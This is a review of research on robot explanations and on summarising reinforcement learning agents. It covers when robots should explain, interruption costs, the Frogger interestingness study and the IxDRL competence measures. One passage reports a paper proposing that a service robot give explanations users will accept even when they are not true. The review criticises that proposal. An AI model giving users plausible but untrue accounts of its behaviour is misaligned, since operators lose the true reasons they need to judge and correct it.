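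Wang and colleagues then designed a much simpler model of the user than the one in ACT-R. For each action, the robot keeps a list of the actions that this user expects to follow. If the next action is not on the list, the robot explains it and adds it. A robot that starts with empty lists explains everything once and then stops explaining, and it can keep separate lists for different users. But the lists don't record why the robot takes an action. If the robot has already explained going from the table to the dishwasher because the door was shut, it won't explain the same move when the reason is a leak. The researchers ran the method in a simulated household but did not test it on people.

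The study described above cannot show whether people want explanations of ordinary behaviour, because every scenario contained a likely surprise. For *When Do People Want an Explanation from a Robot?* (2024), Wachowiak, Fenn and colleagues showed 186 people 16 videos, some of which showed a robot succeeding normally. In the others, the robot was unsure, made an error, chose a poor path or grasp, could not do the task, broke a social norm or met unforeseen circumstances. People rated an explanation of why the robot acted as it did among the two best responses in every situation except a normal success. Apologies and requests for help suited far fewer situations.

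This supports explaining selectively, but some of the situations that called for an explanation fall outside SRI's triggers, which mostly cover an agent that does something sensible for a hidden reason. When a robot drops a cup, for example, there is no decision for the self-reflection layer to justify.

Han and Yanco (2020), in *Reasons People Want Explanations After Unrecoverable Pre-Handover Failures*, studied a failure of this kind. In an online experiment, 372 people watched a video of a robot failing to hand over a cup that, unknown to them, was slightly out of its reach. The robot did nothing, looked at the cup, or looked at it and repeatedly moved its arm towards it. It did each of these with or without shaking its head, which made six conditions. Participants wanted an explanation in all six. The gestures tended to add to the confusion. People took the head-shake for disobedience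 and could not tell what the arm movements were for. *Human Perception of Robot Failure and Explanation* (Ngo, 2024) reports an in-person study comparing ways of explaining failures, in which people again preferred speech to gestures.

Han and Yanco also asked people why they wanted an explanation, and sorted the free-text answers. The most common reason was a failure to meet expectations, but only 26% of participants gave it. Another 22% wanted to confirm that the robot could do the task, would do it, or would do it correctly. About 12% wanted to fix the robot or get it fixed, and 6% wanted to correct their own behaviour so that the robot would work. People who did not mention their expectations may still have been surprised, so the 26% does not measure how many were surprised. Even so, many of the reasons concern what to do next, much like the forward-looking triggers of curiosity that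 Liquin and Lombrozo found.

### Timing and the cost of interrupting

A robot can sometimes explain a failure before it happens. In *Reactive or Proactive?*, LeMasurier, Gautam and colleagues (2024) had a robot put screws into a tray while an experimenter emptied the screw bin, moved it, or left the tray out of reach. One version of the robot reported only that it could not complete its task. A reactive version waited for an action to fail and then named it. A proactive version continuously checked the assumptions behind each step, such as whether the tray was within reach, and gave an explanation as soon as one proved false. Each of the 186 participants watched one video of each version.

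When the tray was out of reach, 81% of people correctly identified the cause after the proactive explanation, 39% after the reactive one and 33% after the bare report. Trust averaged 4.5, 4.1 and 3.7 on a seven-point scale, and 127 people preferred the proactive version. The advantage may not come from timing, though, because only the early explanations contained the actual cause. Content may also have affected the ratings of timing, since people judged the reactive explanation's timing more appropriate than the bare report's, although both came at the same moment.

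A robot that explains its decisions early also risks explaining too often. Suppose a hospital robot makes 200 decisions in a shift, 10 of which would surprise the nurse. If its predictor correctly flags nine of those 10 and wrongly flags 10% of the other 190, the robot will send her 28 messages, 19 of them unnecessary.

The threshold should depend on what a message costs her. Let p be the probability that she will be surprised, B the time she loses to an unexplained surprise, and C the time a message takes. If the message always prevents the loss, explaining saves time on average when

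p > C / B.

If the operator would spend 60 seconds finding out why the robot turned round, and a message takes 5 seconds to read, the robot should explain whenever the probability that she will be surprised is above 0.08. If the message interrupts her while she is counting tablets and she has to start again, it takes up 40 seconds of her time in total, and the threshold rises to 0.67. A robot that can wait until she has finished counting can keep the lower threshold, provided the explanation is still useful by then.

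Experiments support the concern about interruptions. *Real-Time Service Robot Replanning via Simple Button Interaction for Improved Task Success* (2026) describes one by Bailey and colleagues, in which people were slower, more anxious and more prone to errors when a computer interrupted them in the middle of a task than when it interrupted them at a natural break. In a test with 12 people for *Navigation Explainability for Object Avoidance with LLMs for Assistive Robots* (2026), moderately frequent explanations that integrated the context scored 3.74 for satisfaction, and very frequent updates scored 3.26. The difference in trust was not statistically significant after correction for multiple comparisons. In *Efficiently Explained*, Bairy and Fränzle propose using a cognitive model of attention to decide when and how often a system should give explanations.

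The right frequency may also depend on the person. In *When May I Help You?* (2026), participants who had experience with robots rated a robot as less intelligent when it took the initiative, while those without experience rated it as more competent and felt less discomfort with it. The experiment tested offers of help rather than explanations, and only eight inexperienced participants met the robot that took the initiative. Wachowiak and colleagues, by contrast, found no significant link between people's general attitude to robots and the responses they preferred.

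### Expectations the robot has no record of

A robot can correctly predict that an operator will be surprised without identifying what she wants to know. Sakai and Nagai (2021), in *Explainable Autonomous Robots*, give the example of a person who asks for a cold fizzy drink and sees the robot head for the pantry instead of the refrigerator. She may wonder what it is doing (fetching the drink), how a warm drink will get cold (it will add ice), or why it is ignoring the refrigerator (her brother drank the cold one that morning). The last answer is useless if she already knows about her brother. The robot therefore needs an estimate of how this user predicts its behaviour, and the review *Causal-based approaches to explain and learn from self-extension* (2026) includes a similar requirement. Expectation norms need no such estimate because they treat all operators alike, so they cannot distinguish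 a nurse on her first day from one who has worked with the robot for a year.

As an alternative, Stange and Kopp's *Towards Robots at Meet Users’ Need for Explanation* proposes waiting for signs that a person needs an explanation, but by then the person has already been surprised. The robot could also behave as people expect, so that there is less to explain. Sakai and Nagai think the balance between explaining and behaving predictably depends on the setting, because a rescue team may have no time for explanations while a household usually does. Behaving predictably can make the robot's route longer, by 3 metres per trip in the example with the two doors.

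*Defining Explainable AI for Requirements Analysis* (2026) also recommends changing the behaviour in some cases. It argues that, for a service robot, an explanation the user is likely to accept may be better than a true one, as long as it plausibly fits what she will see the robot do. That might spare a customer some confusion, but it is a poor rule for an operator, who needs the real reason to judge whether the robot will cope next time.

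Predicting surprise also does not help with behaviour that people have come to expect, such as the hospital robot slowing at glass doors. If the robot gets stuck at one of them every morning, a system that tracks the nurse's expectations will soon stop explaining the delay. The assumption checks that LeMasurier and colleagues built would keep reporting the problem, because they respond to the robot's inability to continue, whatever she expects.

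## A Frogger-playing agent that picks out moments worth showing

An agent that learned by trial and error has a policy and a value function, but not the logged reasons that SRI's self-reflection layer relies on. *Interestingness Elements for Explainable Reinforcement Learning through Introspection* (Sequeira, Yeh and Gervasio, 2019) proposed searching the agent's history for moments that would help a person understand it. *Interestingness Elements for Explainable Reinforcement Learning* (Sequeira and Gervasio, 2020) tested the method on people who watched three agents play the video game Frogger. Sequeira and Gervasio call the properties that make a moment worth showing "interestingness elements", a term they took from data mining rather than the psychology of curiosity.

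In Frogger, the player moves a frog from the bottom of the screen across a road, then across a river by jumping between logs, to a lilypad at the top. The player completes a level by getting two frogs onto lilypads, after which the cars and logs speed up. The player has three lives and loses one when a car hits the frog, when the frog falls into the river or drifts off the screen on a log, or when the player uses up the level's 100 moves. SRI's agents perceived only one thing in each of four directions: a car, a log, water, a lilypad, the edge of the screen, or nothing.

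### Four analyses of the agent's history

While it plays, the agent counts how often it meets each situation, takes each action there and reaches each next situation. If it has moved up 200 times from one situation and landed on a log 150 of those times, it estimates the chance of landing on a log at 0.75. It also keeps the value estimates that its learning method already produces. In the experiment, these records covered 2,000 training games and 2,000 games after training. Counting works only if the same situations keep coming back, so Sequeira and Gervasio (2023) later devised other measures for agents with neural networks.

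Frequency analysis finds the situations the agent has met most and least often. In the Frogger experiment, situations with 15,000 or more visits counted as frequent, and those with 150 or fewer counted as infrequent. Frequent situations show a viewer the agent's ordinary behaviour, including how it handles recurring difficulties. Infrequent situations may expose gaps in the agent's knowledge, since it has had little practice in them. Sequeira and Gervasio suggest that the agent could ask a person which action to take in these situations.

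An agent may also visit a place rarely for other reasons, though. In a maze, it may seldom enter a corridor because the corridor leads nowhere useful, and asking for guidance there would waste the person's time. High counts can also obscure gaps in an agent's knowledge. The Frogger agents cannot tell empty road from empty grass, so a high count may combine a place the agent knows well with one it has hardly visited. Ramakrishnan and colleagues' simulated car had the same problem with ambulances.

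Execution certainty measures how consistently the agent acts in a situation. The program computes

ξ = −Σ pₐ ln pₐ / ln N,

where pₐ is the share of visits on which the agent took action a, and N is the number of possible actions, four in Frogger. An agent that always moves the same way scores 0, and one that divides its moves equally between two directions scores 0.5. If it goes up 40% of the time and takes the other directions 30%, 20% and 10% of the time, it scores 0.92. The researchers treated scores of 0.1 or less as certain and 0.85 or more as uncertain.

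When the agent is certain about what to do, it has usually learned that part of the task well. When it is uncertain, it could ask for help, or its designer could give it more training. Sequeira and Gervasio give the example of an agent in a combat game that meets a larger enemy force than any it met in training and spreads its choices over many actions. But an agent may also vary its actions because they all work equally well. It then has no knowledge gap and needs no help, but the score cannot distinguish this case from the first.

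It also includes the agent's early training, when the agent tries actions almost at random. Sequeira and Gervasio wanted this because it preserves evidence of what was hard to learn. However, a situation the agent met mostly in its first games can look uncertain even if the trained agent consistently chooses the same action there.

Transition-value analysis looks for peaks and troughs in the value function. A situation s is a maximum if

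V(s) ≥ V(s′)

for every situation s′ that the agent has seen follow it, and a minimum if the inequality runs the other way. For the best Frogger agent, the maxima had the frog on a log facing a lilypad, and the minima included the restart after a death or a success. Maxima show a person what the agent has learned to aim for, so that she can check it against what she wanted. Minima show how it copes with trouble. Neither gives the agent an obvious reason to ask for guidance, but both can help a designer decide whether to change its rewards, its sensors or its training.

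Sequence analysis searches the agent's history for the most likely route from a minimum to each maximum, then chooses the maximum with the highest product of likelihood and value. A maximum worth 4,000 points that the agent reaches with probability 0.5 scores 2,000, so it is chosen over one worth 5,000 points at probability 0.3, which scores 1,500. The resulting sequence shows purposeful behaviour, from difficulty to success, and mainly fills a gap in the viewer's knowledge. The viewer can also choose her own start and end points to see what the agent would probably do between them.

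The Frogger experiment tested only whether people could judge the agents from the moments the program selected. The agents never requested guidance.

### From moments to videos

*A Survey of Explainable Reinforcement Learning* (2025) classes the method as a form of policy summary, which gives people a few informative stretches of behaviour from which to judge an agent's strengths and weaknesses. The videos build on earlier work by Amir and Amir (2018), in *HIGHLIGHTS*, who score the importance of a situation as

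I(s) = max Q(s, a) − min Q(s, a),

where Q(s, a) is the total future reward the agent expects if it takes action a in situation s and then follows its policy. The maximum and minimum run over the available actions, so a situation is important if a wrong move there would cost a lot. In two experiments with Pac-Man agents, the odds that people picked the better of two players were 2.4 and 3.1 times as high after these highlights as after random clips.

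Importance depends on the agent's own values, and Amir and Amir warn that a poor agent may not recognise the situations people would consider important. Selecting by importance also picks out only high-stakes moments. SRI's method keeps the highlight format but can fill the video with any of the elements, including dull and familiar moments.

Each clip in the Frogger videos lasts 21 steps, or about five seconds, with the chosen moment in the middle. The picture fades in and out around it, because in early trials people could not always tell which part mattered. The researchers removed the score, the level and the remaining lives from the screen so viewers had to judge the play itself.

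Without a further rule, four clips of the same kind might be almost identical. When the program has enough clips and finds another candidate, it therefore considers all of them together and drops one, keeping the set with the highest value of

(largest distance between any two clips) × (smallest distance between any two clips).

Distance runs from 0 to 1. In Frogger, it depends on the difference in game score between the two moments.

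Suppose the program wants three clips and has found moments at scores of 0, 0.1 and 1, after rescaling. The product is 1 × 0.1 = 0.1. If the program then finds a moment at 0.5, using it in place of the one at 0.1 raises the product to 1 × 0.5 = 0.5, so it makes the swap. The viewer then sees the early, middle and late game instead of two similar clips from the start. But score is a crude measure of difference, because two deaths at the same score have a distance of zero even if a car caused one and the river the other.

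A variant of Amir and Amir's method instead promotes diversity by comparing each new moment with the most similar clip already in the video and keeping the more important of the two. In their second experiment, this variant multiplied the odds of a correct choice by 4.2 in the hardest comparison, between two agents of nearly equal skill.

### Three agents, two of them flawed

Sequeira and Gervasio trained three agents by the same method and gave two of them a deliberate flaw. After training, each agent played 2,000 games, in which it could lose at most 6,000 lives. The table shows the results.

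| Agent | Mean level reached | Lives lost in the river | Lives lost to cars | Lives lost by running out of moves | Total lives lost |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Optimized | 4.6 | 2,395 | 1,051 | 14 | 3,460 |
| High-vision | 2.0 | 411 | 888 | 3,027 | 4,326 |
| Fear-water | 1.0 | 0 | 3,604 | 2,396 | 6,000 |

The Optimized agent detects cars up to 60 pixels to the side and 40 pixels ahead or behind. One move covers 40 pixels. The High-vision agent detects cars up to 140 pixels to the side and 120 pixels ahead or behind. This longer range makes it a worse player because its description of a situation doesn't include distance, so a car three moves away looks the same as one about to hit the frog. It became very cautious on the road, and 70% of the lives it lost were due to running out of moves.

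Fear-water sees as well as Optimized but loses 10,000 points for dying in the river, where the other agents lose 200. Reaching a lilypad earns 5,000. If entering the river could end only in a lilypad or a death, the attempt would gain points on average whenever the chance of dying was below 96% under the usual penalty, but only below 33% under Fear-water's. The researchers also started this agent with low estimates for actions it had not tried, which discouraged exploration. It learned to cross the road but did not jump onto the logs, and it usually died when a car hit it near the strip of grass beside the river.

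Fear-water's value predictions were off by an average of 30 points, compared with 270 for Optimized and 196 for High-vision. Its error was low because it had met few of the large rewards and sudden deaths that made the better players' outcomes harder to predict. Judging Fear-water by this error alone can therefore make it look like a good learner, even though the other two play better.

Another analysis in the framework does detect the flaw, but the experiment with viewers did not include it. The designer lists the situations she expects the agent to value, and the program compares them with the agent's maxima. In Frogger, the listed situations are those with a lilypad directly ahead. Every maximum of Optimized and High-vision was on the list, but none of Fear-water's three were. The situation Fear-water valued most had water ahead, a car behind and the edge of the screen to the left. The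 agent could not have found this fault from its own history, because the comparison depends on the designer's list.

### What viewers judged

The researchers recruited 82 people online and excluded five who failed most of a quiz on the rules or finished in under six minutes, which left 77. Each person saw six of 11 kinds of summary, with videos of all three agents side by side. The instructions called the agents "players" so that viewers would think they were watching people.

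Six kinds of summary each contained four clips of a single type, such as four maxima. Three others combined two opposite types, with two clips of each. Another had one clip of each of the six types, and the last was a single longer sequence from a minimum to a maximum.

Viewers marked the regions of the screen where each agent normally spent more time and those where it needed more practice. They then rated, from 1 to 5, whether the agent could reach advanced levels and whether it needed help to improve. The researchers compared these answers with the agent's actual time in each region, its deaths there, the average level it reached and the average number of lives it lost.

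For the questions about regions, they used the Jensen-Shannon divergence, which is 0 when two distributions are identical and 1 when they do not overlap. With H for entropy in bits, it is

JSD(P, Q) = H((P + Q)/2) − (H(P) + H(Q))/2.

If an agent died only on the road, but viewers split their answers equally between the road and the river, the divergence would be 0.31.

The table gives the divergence for the practice question. The last two columns compare the three agents with one another, using viewers' average ratings and the agents' average performance. Lower values are better throughout.

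| Clips in the video | Practice, Optimized | Practice, High-vision | Advanced levels, agents compared | Needs help, agents compared |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Maxima | 0.01 | 0.47 | 0.28 | 0.03 |
| Minima | 0.35 | 0.08 | 0.51 | 0.53 |
| Certain | 0.02 | 0.63 | 0.09 | 0.02 |
| Uncertain | 0.29 | 0.18 | 0.04 | 0.21 |
| Frequent | 0.02 | 0.16 | 0.00 | 0.73 |
| Infrequent | 0.00 | 0.75 | 0.92 | 0.03 |
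| Maxima and minima | 0.47 | 0.03 | 0.10 | 0.04 |
| Certain and uncertain | 0.35 | 0.23 | 0.23 | 0.06 |
| Frequent and infrequent | 0.01 | 0.04 | 0.06 | 0.06 |
| One of each type | 0.36 | 0.15 | 0.52 | 0.24 |
| Sequence | 0.01 | 0.32 | 0.12 | 0.02 |

### Why good moments or bad moments alone mislead

A video of good moments doesn't show how rare they are. Suppose one agent reaches a lilypad on nine attempts out of ten and another on one out of ten. Over 2,000 games, both will have more than enough successes to fill four clips, and more than enough failures. A viewer who sees only successes or only failures may not be able to tell which agent is better.

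Viewers' ratings of whether the agents could reach advanced levels fit this account. The researchers measured how far these ratings were from the truth using the Hellinger distance, which also runs from 0 to 1. For High-vision, the distance was 0.95 when people saw only maxima and 0.48 when they saw only minima. For Optimized, it was 0.27 with maxima and 0.56 with minima. Viewers judged the strong player more accurately from good moments and the weaker one from bad moments, but an operator who doesn't yet know which kind of agent she has cannot use that to choose a video.

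Sequeira and Gervasio recommend showing both extremes. When the question was where the High-vision agent needed practice, the divergence fell from 0.75 with infrequent moments alone to 0.03 with maxima and minima together. But that combination was the worst of the 11 kinds of summary for the same question about the Optimized agent, at 0.47, while infrequent moments alone scored 0.00. Combining certain and uncertain moments gave worse results on this question for both agents than uncertain moments alone. The evidence for showing both extremes comes mostly from frequency, because frequent and infrequent moments together are the only kind of summary that stays below 0.1 in every column of the table.

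The summary with one clip of each type left viewers less confident than any other summary and did poorly on most questions. Sequeira and Gervasio think that so many kinds of moment confused people, and that the clips of rare and uncertain situations made the agents look worse than they were. Their verdict is a little harsh, because the summary did well on the question of where the agents spent their time. Its average divergence on that question was 0.17 across the three agents, and only the combination of certain and uncertain moments did better, at 0.15.

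The practice scores need some caution because the researchers determined the correct answers by counting deaths in each region, which left out lives lost by running out of moves. For High-vision, this excludes 3,027 of 4,326 lost lives, including those it lost because it crossed the road slowly. Fear-water has no river deaths, so a viewer who correctly saw that it needed to practise jumping onto logs would be marked wrong. The table therefore omits Fear-water's practice scores.

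The study also did not compare the summaries with random clips or ordinary play, so it can show that some selections inform people better than others, but not that any of them is more informative than watching the agent for 20 seconds. Between 36 and 50 people judged each kind of summary. Most videos had only four clips, so a different choice of clips might have changed some of the numbers considerably.

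### The 0.99 distances for Fear-water

For Fear-water, the Hellinger distance between viewers' ratings and the truth was 0.99 in 21 of 22 cases and 0.98 in the other. Taken at face value, this means everyone misjudged the agent, whatever they watched. Sequeira and Gervasio cite these distances, along with the answers about regions, as evidence that the agent's behaviour was too limited for any element to reveal much about it.

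The measure itself forces the result. The researchers modelled both the ratings and the true scores as normal distributions. *A Tight Lower Bound for the Hellinger Distance* (2020) gives the squared distance between two such distributions, with means m₁ and m₂ and standard deviations σ₁ and σ₂, as

H² = 1 − √(2σ₁σ₂ / (σ₁² + σ₂²)) × exp(−(m₁ − m₂)² / (4(σ₁² + σ₂²))).

Fear-water reached level 1 and lost three lives in every game, so the standard deviation of its true scores, σ₂, is zero. This makes the square root zero and the distance 1, whatever the two means are. If software replaces the zero with a tiny number, the distance is slightly lower. For example, it is 0.99 if the means are identical and σ₂ is one five-thousandth of the standard deviation of the ratings.

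Viewers could therefore have been right about Fear-water on average and still have received a distance of 0.99, because they did not all give the same rating. The distances are no evidence of how well people understood this agent. The other two agents have the same problem to a lesser degree, since their distances also combine errors in the average rating with differences in spread.

The comparison between agents avoids the problem because it uses only averages, though Sequeira and Gervasio added it because people who saw three videos side by side might have ranked the players instead of rating each on its own. The divergence was 0.12 or less on both questions for four kinds of summary: certain moments, the combined maxima and minima, the combined frequent and infrequent moments, and the single sequence. People who watched these had a fairly accurate idea of how Fear-water compared with the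 other agents. With minima alone, the divergence was above 0.5 on both questions, because Fear-water's failures looked much like the other agents' failures.

There is better evidence that Fear-water's behaviour gave the summaries little to choose from. The researchers measured how much the kind of summary changed viewers' ratings, using an effect size, ε², that does not depend on the true scores. It was between 0.32 and 0.40 for Optimized and High-vision but only 0.07 for Fear-water, which viewers rated similarly whichever moments they saw.

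### Understanding without a test of curiosity

The viewers' answers measure how well they understood the agents. Viewers were not asked which moments had surprised them, what they wanted to know or whether they would have chosen to watch those clips. The study therefore cannot show that the program found the moments people were curious about, and curiosity theory gives some reason to doubt that it did.

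The program defines rarity from the agent's history, so a moment that is common for the agent can still be new to the viewer. Fear-water died under cars thousands of times, which makes the moments before such a death ordinary for the agent. A first-time viewer might ask why the frog keeps turning back into the traffic when the river is right in front of it. This is the agent's most typical behaviour, so a video of rare moments could leave it out.

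Amir, Doshi-Velez and Sarne (2019), in *Summarizing agent strategies*, noted that an automatic summary may miss situations a user cares about. They proposed letting users request other situations, such as the riskiest ones a rescue robot could meet, and using those requests to improve later summaries. The requests would also provide some direct evidence of curiosity, because researchers could check how often people asked for moments the program had already ranked highly.

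Viewers also have to work out what each clip means. Sequeira and Gervasio suggest adding a short description of why each clip was included, as well as figures on overall performance, so that four failures do not make a strong agent look weak. *SySLLM* (Admoni, Ben-Porat and Amir, 2025) used a language model to write a summary from a log of 50 games. Of 192 participants, 75.5% preferred the text to highlight videos for understanding the agent's overall behaviour. However, participants given the text were not significantly better at matching a summary to the right agent than those given the videos.

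## Seven measures of competence for deep reinforcement learning agents

The Frogger method's counts are of little use for an agent that plays from the screen, because the agent hardly ever sees the same image twice. Such agents usually learn by deep reinforcement learning, in which neural networks compute the policy and the value function. Sequeira, Hostetler and Gervasio (2022), in *Global and Local Analysis of Interestingness for Competency-Aware Deep Reinforcement Learning*, replaced the counts with five measures calculated from the networks' outputs. Sequeira and Gervasio (2023), in *IXDRL*, added two more and released a toolkit, IxDRL, that calculates all seven.

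IxDRL runs a trained agent many times. At each step it records the networks' outputs, such as the value of the situation and the probability of each action, along with the reward and the agent's choice. It then calculates one number from −1 to 1 for each measure. Each calculation uses only data up to the current step, so that the toolkit can run while the agent works.

Sequeira and Gervasio claim that each measure provides "targets of curiosity", values that might make a person want to investigate the policy further. They cite Hoffman and colleagues for the idea. They chose the measures based on their own view of what an operator or teammate might look for, rather than on a study of operators' questions.

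### Value, Goal Conduciveness and Incongruity

Value shows how much future reward the agent expects. IxDRL takes the output of the value function and rescales it to v, which is 0 for the lowest value in all the recorded runs and 1 for the highest. Then

Value = 2v − 1.

If the recorded values run from −20 to 80, a situation worth 55 has v = 0.75 and a Value of 0.5. Sequeira and Gervasio take a high Value as a sign that the agent is near its goal, and a low Value as a sign that it is far away. They suggest no response to either except a closer look. Because Value is scaled to the agent's own runs, even a poor agent scores 1 at its best moment, so a person can't use Value to compare two agents.

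Goal Conduciveness measures how fast the agent is moving towards its goal or away from it:

Goal Conduciveness = sin(arctan(100 × dv/dt)).

IxDRL estimates the rate of change, dv/dt, from the last three steps, and the sine and arctangent keep the result between −1 and 1. A steady rise in v of 0.001 a step gives a measure of 0.10, and a rise of 0.01 a step gives 0.71. A sharp fall should prompt the operator to inspect what happened, since an outside event may have upset her expectations as well as the agent's. The measure won't show her how bad the event was, because a steady fall of 0.05 a step already gives −0.98 and one ten times as fast gives −1.00.

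Incongruity compares the agent's prediction with what followed:

Incongruity = r + γV(s′) − V(s),

where s is the previous situation, s′ the current one, r the reward in between and γ the discount factor. This is the temporal-difference error, which many learning algorithms try to reduce during training. Suppose the value falls from 0.8 to 0.3 in one step, with no reward and a discount factor of 0.99. Incongruity is then 0 + 0.99 × 0.3 − 0.8, or about −0.50. IxDRL divides the result by the range of rewards in the task, so if rewards run from −1 to 1, the final figure is −0.25.

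When Incongruity is large, the system should alert the operator that events are departing from their expected course. A fall in value alone does not make Incongruity large. If an agent expects one last reward of 1 and collects it, its value drops and Goal Conduciveness turns negative, but Incongruity stays at zero because the reward offsets the drop.

The expectation here comes from the agent's value function, not from the operator, so any errors in that function carry over to all three measures. A low Incongruity also does not prove that an agent is skilled. Fear-water, the flawed Frogger agent with the small prediction errors, would probably have had low Incongruity too.

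### Confidence and Riskiness

Confidence measures how strongly the policy favours some actions over others:

Confidence = 1 − 2J,

where J is the normalised entropy that the Frogger study used for execution certainty, which is 0 if the agent always takes the same action and 1 if all actions are equally likely. But IxDRL takes the probabilities from the trained policy instead of from past counts, so the random moves of early training no longer distort it. For continuous actions, such as the force on a robot's joint, the toolkit uses a related measure of spread. Low Confidence should prompt the agent to ask a person for guidance, or its designer to give it more training on that part of the task.

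Riskiness should pick out moments when the difference between the right and the wrong action is large. If the agent has learned a value Q(s, a) for each action, the natural choice is the best action's value minus the worst's, which is the quantity Amir and Amir call importance. The StarCraft agent learned action probabilities instead, so the researchers used

Riskiness = 2(p₁ − p₂) − 1,

where p₁ and p₂ are the probabilities of the two likeliest actions. They suggest that an operator could use high Riskiness to specify when the agent must never take a certain action.

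| Probabilities of four actions | Confidence | Riskiness |
|---|---|---|
| 0.97, 0.01, 0.01, 0.01 | 0.76 | 0.92 |
| 0.4, 0.3, 0.2, 0.1 | −0.85 | −0.80 |
| 0.25, 0.25, 0.25, 0.25 | −1 | −1 |
| 0.5, 0.5, 0, 0 | 0 | −1 |

The last row shows a flaw in this version of Riskiness, which measures how strongly the policy prefers a single action, whatever is at stake. Suppose a robot is at a junction where two paths are equally good and the other two lead off a cliff. A well-trained policy splits its choices between the good paths, so Riskiness is at its minimum despite the cliff.

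Sequeira and Gervasio expect Riskiness to be close to Confidence, but think it may also reveal situations in which one action is much less likely than all the others. The printed formula can't reveal these situations because it leaves out the least likely action. With four actions, a policy that chooses equally among three and never takes the fourth scores −1, the same as a policy that chooses uniformly at random.

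### Stochasticity and Familiarity

Stochasticity is an estimate of aleatoric uncertainty. It needs an agent whose networks predict probabilities for a range of outcomes and not only an average. The Breakout agent, for example, assigns a probability to each of 51 possible future rewards between −10 and 10. For each action, IxDRL calculates an index of dispersion,

D = 2 Σ dₖ / (K − 1),

where K is the number of possible outcomes in order, and dₖ is the probability of an outcome no higher than the kth, or one minus that probability, whichever is smaller. D is 0 if a single outcome is certain and 1 if the probability is split equally between the two extremes. Stochasticity is the average over all actions of

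1 − 4|D − 0.5|.

It is meant to identify places where the same action can lead to different results. With 51 possible outcomes, the score is −1 when one outcome is certain and 0.96 when all are equally likely. But an even chance of the best or the worst outcome has D = 1 and also scores −1. An operator would surely want to know about this uncertainty, but the score doesn't show it.

Familiarity is an estimate of epistemic uncertainty. It needs several models, trained separately on different samples of the agent's experience, that each predict the next situation. The more they disagree, the less familiar the situation:

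Familiarity = 1 − (2/K²) Σ d(sᵢ, sⱼ),

where K is now the number of models, d is the distance between two models' predictions on a scale from 0 to 1, and the sum covers every ordered pair. Five models that agree exactly give a Familiarity of 1. If every two of them are 0.1 apart, it is 0.84. Low Familiarity should prompt more exploration or a person's intervention. High Familiarity is weaker evidence because, as Young's proof showed, models can agree and still be ignorant.

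### Three agents, 1,000 runs each

The researchers trained their agents to perform below their best so that there would be weaknesses to find. They then recorded 1,000 runs of each agent.

| Agent | Task | Result | Measures |
|---|---|---|---|
| Breakout | Bounce a ball off a paddle to destroy a wall of bricks | Mean reward 110 ± 143 | All except Familiarity |
| Hopper | Move the three joints of a simulated one-legged robot so that it hops forward | Mean reward 3,415 ± 105 | All seven |
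| StarCraft II | Lead a small army to destroy an enemy building | Goal reached in 36% of runs, army lost in 25%, time ran out in 39% | All except Stochasticity and Familiarity |

Hopper was the most reliable of the three, but its average Confidence was −0.8, compared with about 0 for the StarCraft agent. The comparison is rough because the continuous formula differs from the discrete one. Hopper's Confidence also followed a cycle. For the foot joint, it rose to about 0.3 as the robot prepared to jump and reached its lowest point in mid-air, when moving the foot has little effect. An agent that asked for help whenever its Confidence was low would therefore ask when the answer made little difference.

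Training adds to the problem because the Hopper agent learned by Soft Actor-Critic, a method that rewards the agent for keeping its actions varied as well as for doing well. Its low Confidence is therefore partly by design.

Keshari (2026), in *What Does a ProcGen Generalization Gap Measure?*, found a further reason for low Confidence. In eight video games with 15 possible actions each, between 32% and 66% of the policies' entropy came from choices between actions with identical effects. An agent with low Confidence may still be skilled. In Miner, the policy had 77% of the maximum possible entropy, giving a Confidence of −0.54, yet it scored 5.1 times as much as random play on new levels. In Heist, the policy had 95% of the maximum entropy, giving a Confidence of −0.90, and the agent was indistinguishable from random play.

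High Confidence can also be misleading. When Keshari made the Miner agent always take its most probable action, which amounts to a Confidence of 1, its average score fell from 5.93 to 0.60, below the 1.17 scored by random play.

The averages for Incongruity and Goal Conduciveness were close to zero for all three agents. Sequeira and Gervasio attribute the Incongruity result to predictable rewards, but with an accurate value function, Incongruity would average zero even in a game of pure chance. For example, a bet that wins or loses one point at even odds has an expected value of 0, so Incongruity is +1 half the time and −1 the other half. Sudden rises and falls in value can also cancel out in the average for Goal Conduciveness. These two measures are therefore more useful for finding individual moments than for describing an agent as a whole.

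### Grouping runs by their scores

An overall success rate doesn't show which conditions an agent handles badly. Sequeira and Gervasio therefore grouped the Breakout runs, each of which ended when the agent lost a life, by their average scores on the measures, without using the game score or the number of lives. Fourteen groups scored best on a standard statistic for how well groups separate, but the researchers chose five for a better balance between the number of groups and their sizes.

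| Group | Runs | Mean lives | Mean game score | Mean steps | What happens |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 451 | 3.5 | 12 | 248 | Early in the game, little progress |
| 1 | 226 | 3.7 | 318 | 2,879 | Early in the game, good progress |
| 2 | 70 | 1.0 | 359 | 740 | The ball gets behind the wall and destroys it from above |
| 3 | 190 | 0.3 | 29 | 332 | Few bricks left, and the agent fails to clear them |
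| 4 | 63 | 2.0 | 37 | 166 | The agent misses a ball that bounces off the right side |

The groups differ in performance, although the program had no access to the scores. This is less surprising given that the groups differed mainly in Value and Stochasticity, and Value is a prediction of future score.

Group 3 had the lowest Value, probably in part because its agent had nearly cleared the wall and could expect little reward soon from the few bricks left. If so, Value is a poor guide to how near an agent is to its goal in games that reward each step of progress.

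Group 2 had the highest Stochasticity, yet all 70 of its runs earned 359 points in 740 steps. Sequeira and Gervasio suggest that the agent's moves have no effect while the ball bounces above the wall, so the agent receives different rewards in situations that look the same to it. If so, the high Stochasticity reflects a limit in what the agent could perceive rather than chance in the game. More training with a better view of the ball might remove this uncertainty, although a designer would not expect to be able to remove uncertainty labelled aleatoric. The 63 runs in group 4 were also identical in score and length, so the sample contains far fewer than 1,000 different games.

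The StarCraft analysis was more useful to a designer. The agent starts at the bottom of a map with infantry, either Marines or Marauders, and has to destroy a Command Center at the top. On the way, it can capture one building to gain tanks or another to gain Banshees, which are aircraft that fly over obstacles and that the building's defenders cannot shoot down. Sequeira and colleagues compared whole runs step by step, using a method that can stretch one run to line up with another, and sorted them into seven groups.

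| What happens in the group | Value | Confidence | Riskiness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Marauders attack and fail | −0.48 | 0.03 | 0.11 |
| Marauders win tanks, then wander | −0.71 | −0.37 | −0.27 |
| Marines attack the undefended Command Center, or die attacking elsewhere | −0.39 | 0.31 | 0.35 |
| Marines win tanks and then die, while the tanks wander | −0.69 | −0.26 | −0.13 |
| Marines win Banshees, which destroy the Command Center | 0.04 | 0.36 | 0.36 |
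| The same, but all the Marines die (3 runs) | 0.00 | 0.72 | 0.71 |
| Marines capture both buildings, win tanks, then wander | −0.65 | −0.25 | −0.17 |

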